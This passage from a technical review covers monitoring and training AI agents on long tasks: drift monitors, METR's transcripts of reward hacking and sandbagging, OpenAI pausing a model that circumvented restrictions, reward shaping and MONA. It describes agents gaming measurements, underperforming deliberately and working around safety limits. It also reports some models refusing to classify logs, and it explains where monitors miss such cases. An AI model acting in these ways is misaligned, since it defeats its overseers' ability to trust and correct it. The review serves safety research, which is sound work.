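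The answers to the separate criteria still have to become one score. *OSWorld-Pro* uses the percentage of subgoals that the agent completed, which is sensible when the subgoals matter about equally. In the migration they don't. An agent that achieves nine of ten subgoals scores 90%, even if the tenth was to keep every customer's record. The company could instead make some conditions essential:

S = 0 if any essential condition fails; otherwise S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k

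Here each *c* is the evaluator's score for one of the remaining criteria, from 0 to 1, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Keeping every record would be essential, while rebuilding the indexes and documenting the changes might have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. To use the score as an alarm, the company also chooses a threshold below which a person looks at the job.

Having the trusted model read and score the same trajectory several times shows how stable its verdict is. In the Transect study, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. Disagreements point to unclear criteria or difficult cases. Agreement does not prove that a label is correct, because all five readings may share a mistake.

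### Scoring an unfinished trajectory

A company may not want to wait two days for a verdict. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, update a score after every step, using only what has happened so far. They check whether the agent is still doing the task that the user authorised. For example, the migration agent might finish copying the customer records and then start merging those that look like duplicates. Each command may be reasonable, but the user didn't authorise the merging.

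Before the agent starts, a language model lists what the task requires and what evidence would show that each requirement has been met. After each step, a model fills in a fixed form about what the agent did, why, and on what evidence. Ordinary code then turns the form into three deviations, each between 0 and 1. The role deviation *r* is high when the agent exceeds the scope it was given, the goal deviation *g* when it pursues a different objective, and the evidence deviation *e* when it relies on claims that neither the user nor its observations support. The code combines them:

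u = α_r r + α_g g + α_e e + λφ

The three α weights add up to 1, and λ is 0.25. The last term, φ, is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.4, in which case it is the geometric mean of their excesses over 0.4, each divided by 0.6 so that it runs from 0 to 1. Moderate deviations in all three respects can therefore score slightly higher than a large deviation in one. With equal weights, three deviations of 0.5 give *u* = 0.54, while deviations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.50.

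Small deviations can also add up over time:

s_t = γ s_{t−1} + u_t

If γ were 0.9, a constant deviation of 0.1 would build up to an accumulated score of 1. The monitor raises an alarm when *u* or *s* crosses its threshold, or when another fixed rule requires intervention. No model is used after the forms are complete, so anyone can recompute the scores and see which deviation caused an alarm.

He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 trajectories that Claude Opus 4.6 produced on desktop, financial and medical-record tasks. The agent stayed on task in 80 of them and drifted at a known step in 81. On these two groups, with either of the two larger models filling in the forms, the monitor's F1 score for drift was above 93% in all three areas, and it raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of the harmless trajectories. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share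 of bad trajectories that the monitor catches.

In the other 87 trajectories, the agent's actions looked consistent with the task, but it left requirements unmet, relied on weak evidence or kept going after it had finished. Across nine combinations of task area and model, the monitor's F1 on these trajectories ranged from 0% to 98%, with a median of only 18%. The monitor did best on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when a job is done. In tasks that are mainly reading, an agent that checks its work carefully can look the same as one that only appears to check it.

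A preliminary experiment supports judging steps in context. On trajectories where an agent misused ordinary system tools, He and colleagues tested nine measures of single steps with three models each. They scored each combination by AUC, the probability that a random bad case gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one (guessing gives 50%). The best of the 27 combinations reached 73%, while scores for role, goal and evidence reached at least 97%. In the main test, three monitors that judged general safety hardly ever caught the superficially consistent cases, even though one of them read the full record. Another monitor caught many of these cases but also flagged nearly all the harmless trajectories. He and colleagues conclude that a longer view helps only if the monitor is told which task the agent is supposed to be doing. When they paired a trajectory with the wrong task, their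 own monitor's score rose, as it should.

The comparison with other monitors favours their method, because they designed the drifting trajectories around role, goal and evidence, while most of the other monitors looked for rule violations or general safety risks. A more serious limit is that the trajectories averaged 7.9 steps. If the risk of a false alarm were constant and independent from step to step, a rate of 4.2% over 7.9 steps would be about 0.54% per step. At that rate, the monitor would wrongly flag 42% of harmless 100-step trajectories and raise about 31 false alarms during the migration. The real figures could be much lower, but a test on such short trajectories cannot show whether they are.

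### METR's labelled transcripts

MALT is a broader test of evaluators that read finished transcripts. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, judging 1,014 harmless and finding unwanted behaviour in 1,676. The main categories are reward hacking and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can or sabotages the task.

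METR compared evaluators at a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that they wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts. It judged that its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At this rate, the best evaluators caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with two of METR's original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the logs. Such refusals make it harder to use the most capable models as evaluators, though a different prompt might have avoided them. At the same false-positive rate of 5%, the best evaluators caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80%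 of the sandbagging.

Newer models seem to be much better at detecting reward hacking, but very little better at detecting sandbagging. METR's earlier results may explain the difference. Without access to the agent's private reasoning, evaluators detected reward hacking about as well, since it usually leaves traces in the agent's code, but they were worse at detecting sandbagging. A deliberate mistake can look exactly like an ordinary one, and if the transcript contains no evidence of intent, even a more capable evaluator can't tell them apart.

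The evaluators in METR's original test also missed some obvious cases. In one, an agent tampered with the measurement of its program's speed, and the transcript included the code it used. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had made legitimate improvements without cheating. METR found other obvious cases by different means during its evaluation of GPT-5. The evaluators also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which makes the threshold hard to adjust. Raising it to reduce false alarms works only if doubtful cases score lower than clear ones.

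These detection rates may well be too high for real use because of how the labelled examples were collected. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, which it found through strange scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so the set misses any hacks that nobody noticed. Most of the sandbagging was artificial. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, and a second model then removed references to the instruction from its reasoning. Much of the resulting behaviour was obvious, and METR found no natural examples of the most severe kinds. Reviewers can also dispute the labels, which record whether a model attempted something. Most of the transcripts have been public since October 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training.

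It is unclear whether evaluators do worse on longer tasks. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easily a monitor catches misbehaviour in it. METR thinks this is probably because the set of tasks it used was small and uniform.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most trajectories are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a trusted model flags 80% of bad trajectories and 5% of harmless ones. If a company uses it to score 100,000 trajectories, of which 1% are bad, it flags 800 of the 1,000 bad ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only about 14% of the 5,750 flagged trajectories are bad, and 200 bad ones go unflagged.

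The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common bad trajectories are. The table holds the number of trajectories at 100,000 and the detection rate at 80%.

| Bad trajectories | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 2% | 5% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
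| 1% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |

The last row requires a better evaluator, because raising the same evaluator's threshold would normally lower its detection rate too. Which of the other rows is realistic depends on how common bad trajectories are in practice. MALT can't be used to estimate this, because METR deliberately collected bad examples. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports Transluce's results for 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Models did most of the classifying here too, so these rates have some of the same uncertainty.

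If a person needs an hour to investigate each of the 5,750 alarms, the work takes almost three years. A second evaluator can reduce this work. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones, 720 real and 495 false alarms remain, so 59% are real. Transluce's sceptical reader serves roughly this purpose, though the gain shrinks if both models misread the same kinds of trajectory. The second evaluator also misses 80 bad trajectories, which raises the total that no person reviews to 280.

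Hall and Thompson conclude that current evaluators are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Estimating the rate is indeed easier, because the errors need only be known, not absent. If the evaluator flags a share *a* of all trajectories, detects a share *d* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the rate of bad trajectories is

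p = (a − f) / (d − f)

In the example, (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives the correct 1%. But when bad behaviour is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to *f*, the share of harmless trajectories that the evaluator flags. If the true share is 5.5% but the company believes it is 5%, the company will estimate that about 1.7% of trajectories are bad. People therefore need to check a random sample of the flagged trajectories, and preferably some unflagged ones.

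### METR's AI analysts

In the summer of 2026, two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident that involved AI agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, often with helper agents of their own. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of model access, or about $300 per transcript. That is expensive for one reading, but an expert would have needed weeks to read some of these transcripts.

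The AI analysts made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Their work was hard to check because short passages from the transcripts made little sense without a lot of context. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

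The analysts also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an analyst's summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the action was. This may be partly because the agent gives its own reasons for everything it does, which makes the transcript one-sided. Hiding those reasons from the evaluator might help, but in METR's earlier test it made sandbagging harder to detect.

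METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But no person could have read the material in the time available. Better instructions also improved the analysts' work somewhat. There was little reason to count GPT-5.6 Sol as a trusted model, because it had produced some of the behaviour under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

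### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company began using a model internally that could work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but formed part of a sequence that OpenAI would not have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

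OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long jobs. It also added a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. False alarms are less of a burden for these users than for a central team with 5,750 cases to investigate, because each user handles only their own. But a user who gets many false alarms may begin to approve everything, as tired reviewers do with permission prompts.

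To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and let it run again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a drastic command that did no harm because it timed out before it could run. Its outcome was minor, but an evaluator that grades the model's decisions might rate it as more severe.

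Replaying the incidents that led to the monitor's creation is a sensible first test, since a monitor that misses them is unlikely to catch new ones. It is also an easy test, because the monitor was built in response to those incidents. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in every replay. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, but OpenAI might not have counted circumventions that the monitor missed.

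## Turning a model's judgement into rewards for single steps

A single verdict on the migration gives the training algorithm one number for 5,760 actions. Developers can get a more detailed signal by using a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, to estimate the agent's prospects after each step. The agent earns a reward when the estimate improves. Freezing the model keeps its scores comparable throughout training, but it does not make the model trusted, because a model that gave misleading scores before it was frozen would keep giving them.

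### Why one reward at the end teaches slowly

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the results. Attempt *i* gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the outcome reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of attempts. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

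Suppose one of eight attempts at the migration succeeds. Every action in the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, including any mistakes the agent later repaired, while every action in the other seven gets −0.38, including the sound ones. The eight attempts take 16 days of agents' time and contain 46,080 actions, but the algorithm has only eight pass-or-fail results to learn from.

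If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing. This happens often early in training. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model on several long tasks and found that 96.5% of attempts failed. In 85.6% of the groups of attempts, none succeeded. Human annotators and a language model found useful information in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. That figure is generous because it includes commands that only ran without an error, but it suggests that outcome rewards waste a lot of evidence.

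Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad steps and discourage good ones. *SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to check the subtasks that an agent completed while answering 200 questions. For 26% of the subtasks, the model's verdict disagreed with the verdict on the final answer. The agent had either done the subtask properly but got the answer wrong, or done it badly but got the answer right.

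### Rewarding changes in the estimate

Let V(s) be the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the agent will eventually succeed from state *s*. For a language-model agent, the state is everything that has happened on the task so far. Rewarding the agent with V(s) at every step would encourage it to stall. An agent that stalled for ten steps while V(s) stayed at 0.80 would collect 8 points, far more than the 1 point for finishing the task.

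Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by paying for changes in the estimate. When a step takes the agent from state *s* to state *s′*, it adds the reward

F = γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the sum of the added rewards telescopes. Each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

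[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})] = V(s_T) − V(s₀)

Here is the migration reduced to four steps, with γ = 1:

| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspect a sample of the old dates | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Start the bulk copy, which stops at a malformed date | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Repair the script and copy every record | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
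| Switch the applications to the new database, which works | 0.80 | success (1) | +0.20 |

The rewards sum to 0.70. The last one is the outcome reward of 1 plus a shaping reward of −0.80, because shaping sets the estimate to zero once the job is over and there is no later success to predict. If the final switch had failed, the last reward would have been −0.80 and the sum −0.30. Success therefore earns exactly 1 point more than failure, as it would without the shaping rewards.

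Every policy starts from the same state, so shaping subtracts the same 0.30 from every policy's average return and leaves their ranking, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. More generally, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the shaped return as the original return plus γ^T V(s_T) − V(s₀). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and traced some well-known failures of added rewards to rewards of other forms. For example, an agent that earns a fixed bonus for each backup can repeatedly delete and remake the same backup, collecting the bonus each time. Under shaping, if deleting the backup lowers the estimate by 0.05 and remaking it raises the estimate by 0.05, the agent gains nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

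*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the estimate must be zero in every state where the task ends, because no later step can subtract it. Suppose a developer keeps the final estimate instead. If the starting estimate is 0.30, an agent that succeeds half the time and ends with an average estimate of 0.20 earns 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.40. Another agent succeeds only 30% of the time but leaves the database looking so tidy that its average final estimate is 0.90. It earns 0.30 + 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.90, so training would favour the worse agent. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps the final estimates despite this risk, because setting them to zero gives all attempts that never reach the goal the same return, however close they came.

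### What the guarantee does and does not protect

Shaping works well with an imperfect evaluator because the best policy is still the one that earns the highest outcome reward, even if V is wrong, though the agent may learn more slowly. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms, an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts training with V added to its initial estimates. A good evaluator therefore gives the agent a head start, and the agent can correct the errors from a bad one with enough experience.

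Gathering "enough experience" may be impractical when each attempt takes two days. The theorem is about the best possible policy, and a real training run stops long before it finds one. The theorem also assumes a fixed V. A frozen evaluator meets this condition, but in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that many current systems update their estimates during training, and that common techniques such as rescaling rewards raise further questions about whether the guarantee still holds.

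Shaping also preserves any fault in the outcome reward, such as a record count that the agent can match by deleting customers.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm counts all later rewards when it adjusts an action. Suppose the migration in the example fails after the third step raised the estimate from 0.40 to 0.80. If the algorithm counts all later rewards, the third step gets +0.40 for the rise and −0.80 for the later fall to zero, a total of −0.40. These unfair penalties average out over many attempts, usually sooner if the estimate is good. If the algorithm counts only the step's own reward, the third step gets +0.40, which is fairer if the evaluator was right. But an agent trained this way pursues the evaluator's estimate rather than the outcome, so a short optimisation horizon makes the evaluator's errors matter much more.

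### From mathematical steps to an agent's actions

The best-known early examples of scoring individual steps came from mathematics. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to math problems. A model trained on these labels was better at picking correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

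Labelling an agent's steps in the same way would take a lot of human time. PRM800K has enough labels to cover every action in about 139 two-day migrations. At two minutes per label, one person would need more than 13 years of full-time work to produce that many.

A deeper problem is that an agent's actions are seldom correct or incorrect in the way a proof step is, which either follows from the earlier steps or does not. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and then presses "back", which does almost no harm. Another agent has to post a comment but must first leave the page to log in, a necessary step that takes it away from its target. Every step that led to the loss of the 3,000 records could also be labelled correct.

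Xi and colleagues therefore train an evaluator to predict two quantities. Promise is the expected final reward if the agent takes action a_t in state s_t and then continues as usual, which they write Q(s_t, a_t). Progress is the change in promise since the previous step:

progress = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The evaluator takes the task and the trajectory so far as input. Its training penalises errors in promise and progress equally. The training targets come from final results, which the method passes back to earlier steps by combining them with the evaluator's own later estimates. An older technique restarts the agent 16 times from every step to see how often it succeeds. That took 1.9 times as many tokens as this method on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a simple grid world.

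Xi and colleagues mostly used the evaluator to choose among candidate actions while the agent worked. With the widest search they tried, a small agent had a success rate of 76% on WebShop, compared with 57% when the evaluator was trained only to predict the outcome of whole trajectories. On school mathematics, the gain was only from 72.9% to 73.4%, which fits the idea that progress matters more when steps aren't clearly right or wrong. They also used the evaluator as a reward in training on two tasks. The agent learned better and more steadily than with the alternatives, but they show this as a curve and give no final figure. None of their agent tasks allowed more than 20 rounds of interaction.

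*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a different method, also called AgentPRM, and a second one, InversePRM, which learns step scores from demonstrations of good work and needs no explicit outcome rewards. InversePRM came close to expert performance on simulated household tasks.

### The probability of a known answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gets step rewards without training an evaluator. Its agents answer hard questions by searching documents, and the developers already know the answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the agent from before training reads the transcript so far and computes the probability of the known answer. A call that uncovers good evidence raises this probability.

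Let ℓ_k be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after *k* tool calls. This number is negative and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. The remaining gap is d_k = −ℓ_k + ε, where ε is a small constant (0.1 in training). The estimate and the reward for the next call are

V(S_k) = log(d₀ / d_k)

δ_k = V(S_{k+1}) − V(S_k) = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

The logarithm makes the reward depend on the fraction of the gap that a call closes. Cutting the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns about 0.69, while cutting it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns about 0.02.

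In one case, an agent had to find the former name of the company behind a certain database. After several searches that achieved little, it tried a new query, found a page that gave the name Errplane, and received a reward of +5.44 for that call. In a less reassuring case, an agent already had enough evidence for the right answer when it searched an incomplete page for a surname. It found no match and wrongly concluded that nobody in the group had that name. The search received −4.05, although it was reasonable and the mistake was in the conclusion. The frozen model also assigned the right answer a much lower probability after the "no matches" result.

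The rewards δ_k telescope, so an agent cannot earn more by adding useless calls. But a search may return only a link, whose value becomes clear when the agent opens it. Tao and colleagues therefore credit each call with a weighted average of its own δ and the next two, and add this to the ordinary GRPO advantage at a lower weight. The average no longer telescopes exactly, and TRACE does not set the final estimate to zero, so the 1999 theorem does not apply and training has to rely on the outcome reward to keep the agent working towards the task's goal.

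On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions over a fixed collection of documents, TRACE raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model to 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for outcome-only GRPO. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO. TRACE also did better on three tests that used the open web. The extra computation is one batch of scoring by the frozen model for each trajectory.

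These gains are respectable, but they depend heavily on the settings Tao and colleagues chose. When they gave the step rewards too much weight, the smaller model's score fell to 31.1%. When they looked too many steps ahead, it fell to 28.9%, below outcome-only training. They trained each variation only once, so small differences between the scores mean little.

### Conditions that ordinary code can check

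Zhang and colleagues' method, TRCA, uses a model's judgement before training begins. For each benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 conditions: five about useful evidence (such as the location of an object the agent needs), five about completed parts of the task, and five about invalid actions. During training, ordinary code determines which conditions each action met by comparing the state before and after it, without using a model.

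For the migration, one condition might be that a backup exists before the agent first changes a table. Another might be that every customer number in the old database also appears in the new one.

Let Φ_t be the weighted share of evidence and completion conditions that the agent has met at least once by step *t*. The reward for the step is

r_t = (1 − λ)f_t + λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

The second part rewards only conditions that the agent meets for the first time, so its total has a fixed limit however long the agent works. It has the same form as potential-based shaping with γ = 1, except that the potential is not set to zero at the end. The first part, f_t, adds up all the conditions the action meets, old or new, and subtracts a penalty for invalid actions. It can reward the same condition repeatedly, so needless backups could still receive a small reward. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.8, which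 gives most of the weight to new conditions. Setting it to 1 lowered the success rate on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, from 92.0% to 88.3%.

The table shows success rates for two sizes of agent, averaged over three training runs. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares steps taken in similar situations. TRCA does this too, so part of its advantage over GRPO probably comes from these comparisons and not from the rubric.

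| Benchmark and agent size | GRPO, outcome only | GiGPO | TRCA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 77.9% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.3% | 90.8% | 94.5% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 71.4% | 65.0% | 78.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 75.0% | 72.8% | 83.8% |

The rubric's contribution is clearest on WebShop. On ALFWorld, a recent method with no rubric reached 91.7% with the smaller agent, almost the same as TRCA. But TRCA learned faster than GRPO on one type of household task, succeeding 69.2% of the time after 3,840 practice attempts, compared with 46.7% for GRPO after 6,400.

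The running cost is low because each benchmark needs only one request to a model, but someone has to write code that extracts the relevant facts from each environment. This is easy in a simulated shop that reports the contents of the cart and harder in a company's real systems. The rubric also covers only what its writer thought of, so it might leave out time zones, for example.

### Agreement with a frozen teacher

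SCAD, the method of Wu and colleagues, divides the agent's work in two. A planner chooses subtasks, and a worker carries each one out and sends back a report. A frozen teacher model then goes through the worker's output token by token and computes how likely it would have been to write the same thing. For a token *y* in context *c*, the feedback is

δ = log [P_teacher(y | c) / P_agent(y | c)]

limited to the range from −5 to 5. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the agent gave it 0.2, the feedback is log 3, or about 1.1.

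The worker's advantage is δ, plus the GRPO advantage if that is positive. A failed attempt therefore does not count against subtasks that the worker did well. The planner gets the GRPO advantage whether it is positive or negative, plus a further credit based on comparing different choices made after the same history. Both of the planner's terms depend on whether the final answer matches a reference answer.

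Unlike shaping, teacher feedback rewards the agent for imitating the teacher, whether or not the teacher's way is best. Its average value is highest, at zero, when the agent behaves exactly like the teacher, so only the outcome reward can push the agent beyond the teacher. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agent did slightly better than the teacher, averaging 46.1% on 11 sets of text questions, compared with the teacher's 45.6%.

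Training the same planner and worker on outcomes alone reached 39.9%. Teacher feedback added 3.9 percentage points, extra credit for the planner added 1.2, and treating the planner and worker separately added 1.1. The total gain was larger on questions with images, from 20.0% to 33.1%.

The teacher must score every token of the worker's output, but it is given only the current subtask, so it can score many subtasks in parallel. Training took 4.9 hours, compared with 8.2 hours for a more conventional combination of GRPO and teacher feedback. Neither time includes grading final answers.

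Wu and colleagues also measured how useful the teacher remained as the agent's history grew, by letting it take over from an untrained agent at various points. When it took over after one interaction, its final answers were right 7.8 percentage points more often than the agent's, but after 24 interactions the difference was only 1.3 points. The teacher also became worse at telling correct actions from incorrect ones when it read the full history, and did better when it read only the current subtask. This is a concern for longer jobs, because 24 interactions are a tiny part of a trajectory with 5,760 actions. Showing the evaluator less history helps it judge a single command but, like splitting a log, hides faults that are spread over many steps.

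### Tasks with no answer to check against

All four methods improve on the alternatives in their own tests, but it is hard to tell from the percentages which is best, because the agents and tasks differ. What each method requires matters more to a developer with a new task.

| Method | Question for the model | Known answer | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM, Xi and colleagues | How likely is success after this action, and how has that changed? | Not needed if results are available some other way | Needed to train the evaluator |
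| TRACE, Tao and colleagues | How probable is the known answer, given the transcript so far? | Needed for every step reward | Also used in training |
| TRCA, Zhang and colleagues | Which conditions would count as progress on this kind of task? | Not needed for step rewards | Used in training |
| SCAD, Wu and colleagues | How likely would the teacher have been to write this? | Needed to grade the final answer, but not for teacher feedback | Used for planning and for part of the worker's reward |

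TRACE is the least suited to open-ended work. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for software changes across many files or requests with no single right response. A migration has no short answer whose probability a model could track, and many different scripts could do the job equally well.

An evaluator like AgentPRM could help with the migration if the company had records of earlier migrations and their outcomes. It could then score a new migration on the day it happened, three weeks before the bills arrived. It would help much less with choosing a research direction, because few past choices have results that experts agree on.

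The step rewards of TRCA and the teacher feedback of SCAD don't require a known outcome. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, agents trained only on teacher feedback averaged 38.1% on the text questions, compared with 36.3% for agents trained only on outcomes. Imitation can apparently replace the outcome reward when the teacher is good enough. But these questions had known answers, which the researchers used to confirm that the teacher's feedback helped and to choose which version of the agent to keep. A developer whose task has no known answers would largely have to trust that the teacher, or the rubric, is good.

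Checking the trained agent with similar step scores would not establish that training had improved it. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If a rubric wrongly treats a longer list of sources as better research, an agent trained on it will produce longer lists, and an evaluator using the same rubric will count them as an improvement.

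## Rewarding actions for their predicted consequences

An agent that is scored at each step can still learn a plan that cheats at the end. When the migration agent sets the 3,000 faulty customer records aside at step 1,000, ordinary training credits that step with both its own score and part of the final reward for matching record counts. If setting records aside leads to matching counts often enough, training reinforces it even when the evaluator scored another action higher. Potential-based shaping preserves this incentive because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

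In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to remove it, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. The optimization is "myopic", or short-sighted, because the training algorithm adjusts each action using only the reward for that action. Part of that reward is an evaluator's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

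### Where the foresight comes from

At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

r_i + E[γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i) r_T]

E stands for the average over everything that might follow, and γ is again the discount. MONA favours the action that maximises

r_i + A_i

where A_i is the non-myopic approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The immediate reward r_i is often zero until the task is nearly done, so most of the guidance comes from A_i.

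Suppose that at step 1,000 the agent can either repair the 3,000 records or move them to a temporary table. The evaluator gives repairing an approval of 0.8 and moving 0.6. If the agent repairs the records, the counts match at the end only 70% of the time, because repairs sometimes fail. If it moves the records and later deletes them, the counts always match. Assume that later rewards are not discounted and that later steps get equal approval either way. Under ordinary training, repairing is then worth 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and moving is worth 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the agent is trained to move the records. Under MONA, the values are 0.8 for repairing and 0.6 for moving, so it is trained to repair them.

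The evaluator in this example only has to prefer the repair slightly, for any sensible reason, even if it does not foresee the deletion. If it preferred the temporary table, MONA would train the agent to use one, and the company might still lose the records. But the matching counts at the end would not increase the reward for using the table.

A developer lets the agent work as usual, cuts each trajectory into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs an ordinary training algorithm on these episodes. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans from approvals of their separate steps, much as language models learn to write coherent paragraphs by predicting one token at a time. The plans it learns are the ones that make sense to the evaluator.

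This depends on the evaluator judging an action before seeing its consequences. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on playing the task out to its end, reward hacking returned. Using a forecast also avoids waiting for results.

How well an agent can do under MONA depends on the approvals. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if A_i equals the later reward expected under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If A_i equals the later reward expected when an expert takes over, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because choosing the best action at every step on that assumption cannot lower the expected return below the expert's. In principle, then, MONA can do better than training an agent to copy the expert. Both proofs assume exact approvals and perfect optimisation, and they define success by the designers' reward, which may be faulty.

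### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's safety benefit as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that training uses to adjust that action.

An action affects the next state and, through it, the later states in the task. Ordinary training counts every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. MONA counts only the rewards for the current step. According to the theorem, the agent then has an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval for that action, but not later states or rewards.

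The approval is on that list, so an agent trained with MONA still gains by misleading the evaluator about the current step, for example by adding a confident comment to a bad script. It does not gain from acting now to set up a misleading result later. The theorem also takes the evaluator as given. A scheming evaluator could approve every step that leads to the loss of the 3,000 records, and MONA would train the agent to take those steps.

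Single-step reward hacking is an undesired action that gets a high reward by itself. Sycophancy is an example: a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief, and the user rates the answer highly. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which is enough to get the high reward alone. MONA removes the training incentive only for the multi-step kind. Farquhar and colleagues consider this progress because an agent has fewer ways to deceive an evaluator in one step than in several, and less chance to reach situations that people do not understand.

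Step scores alone don't have this effect. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of MONA's designers, points out that some people once used "process supervision" to mean much the same as MONA. The term now usually means rewarding each step and training the agent to maximise the total reward.

### Easy tests for its own code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In each setting, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

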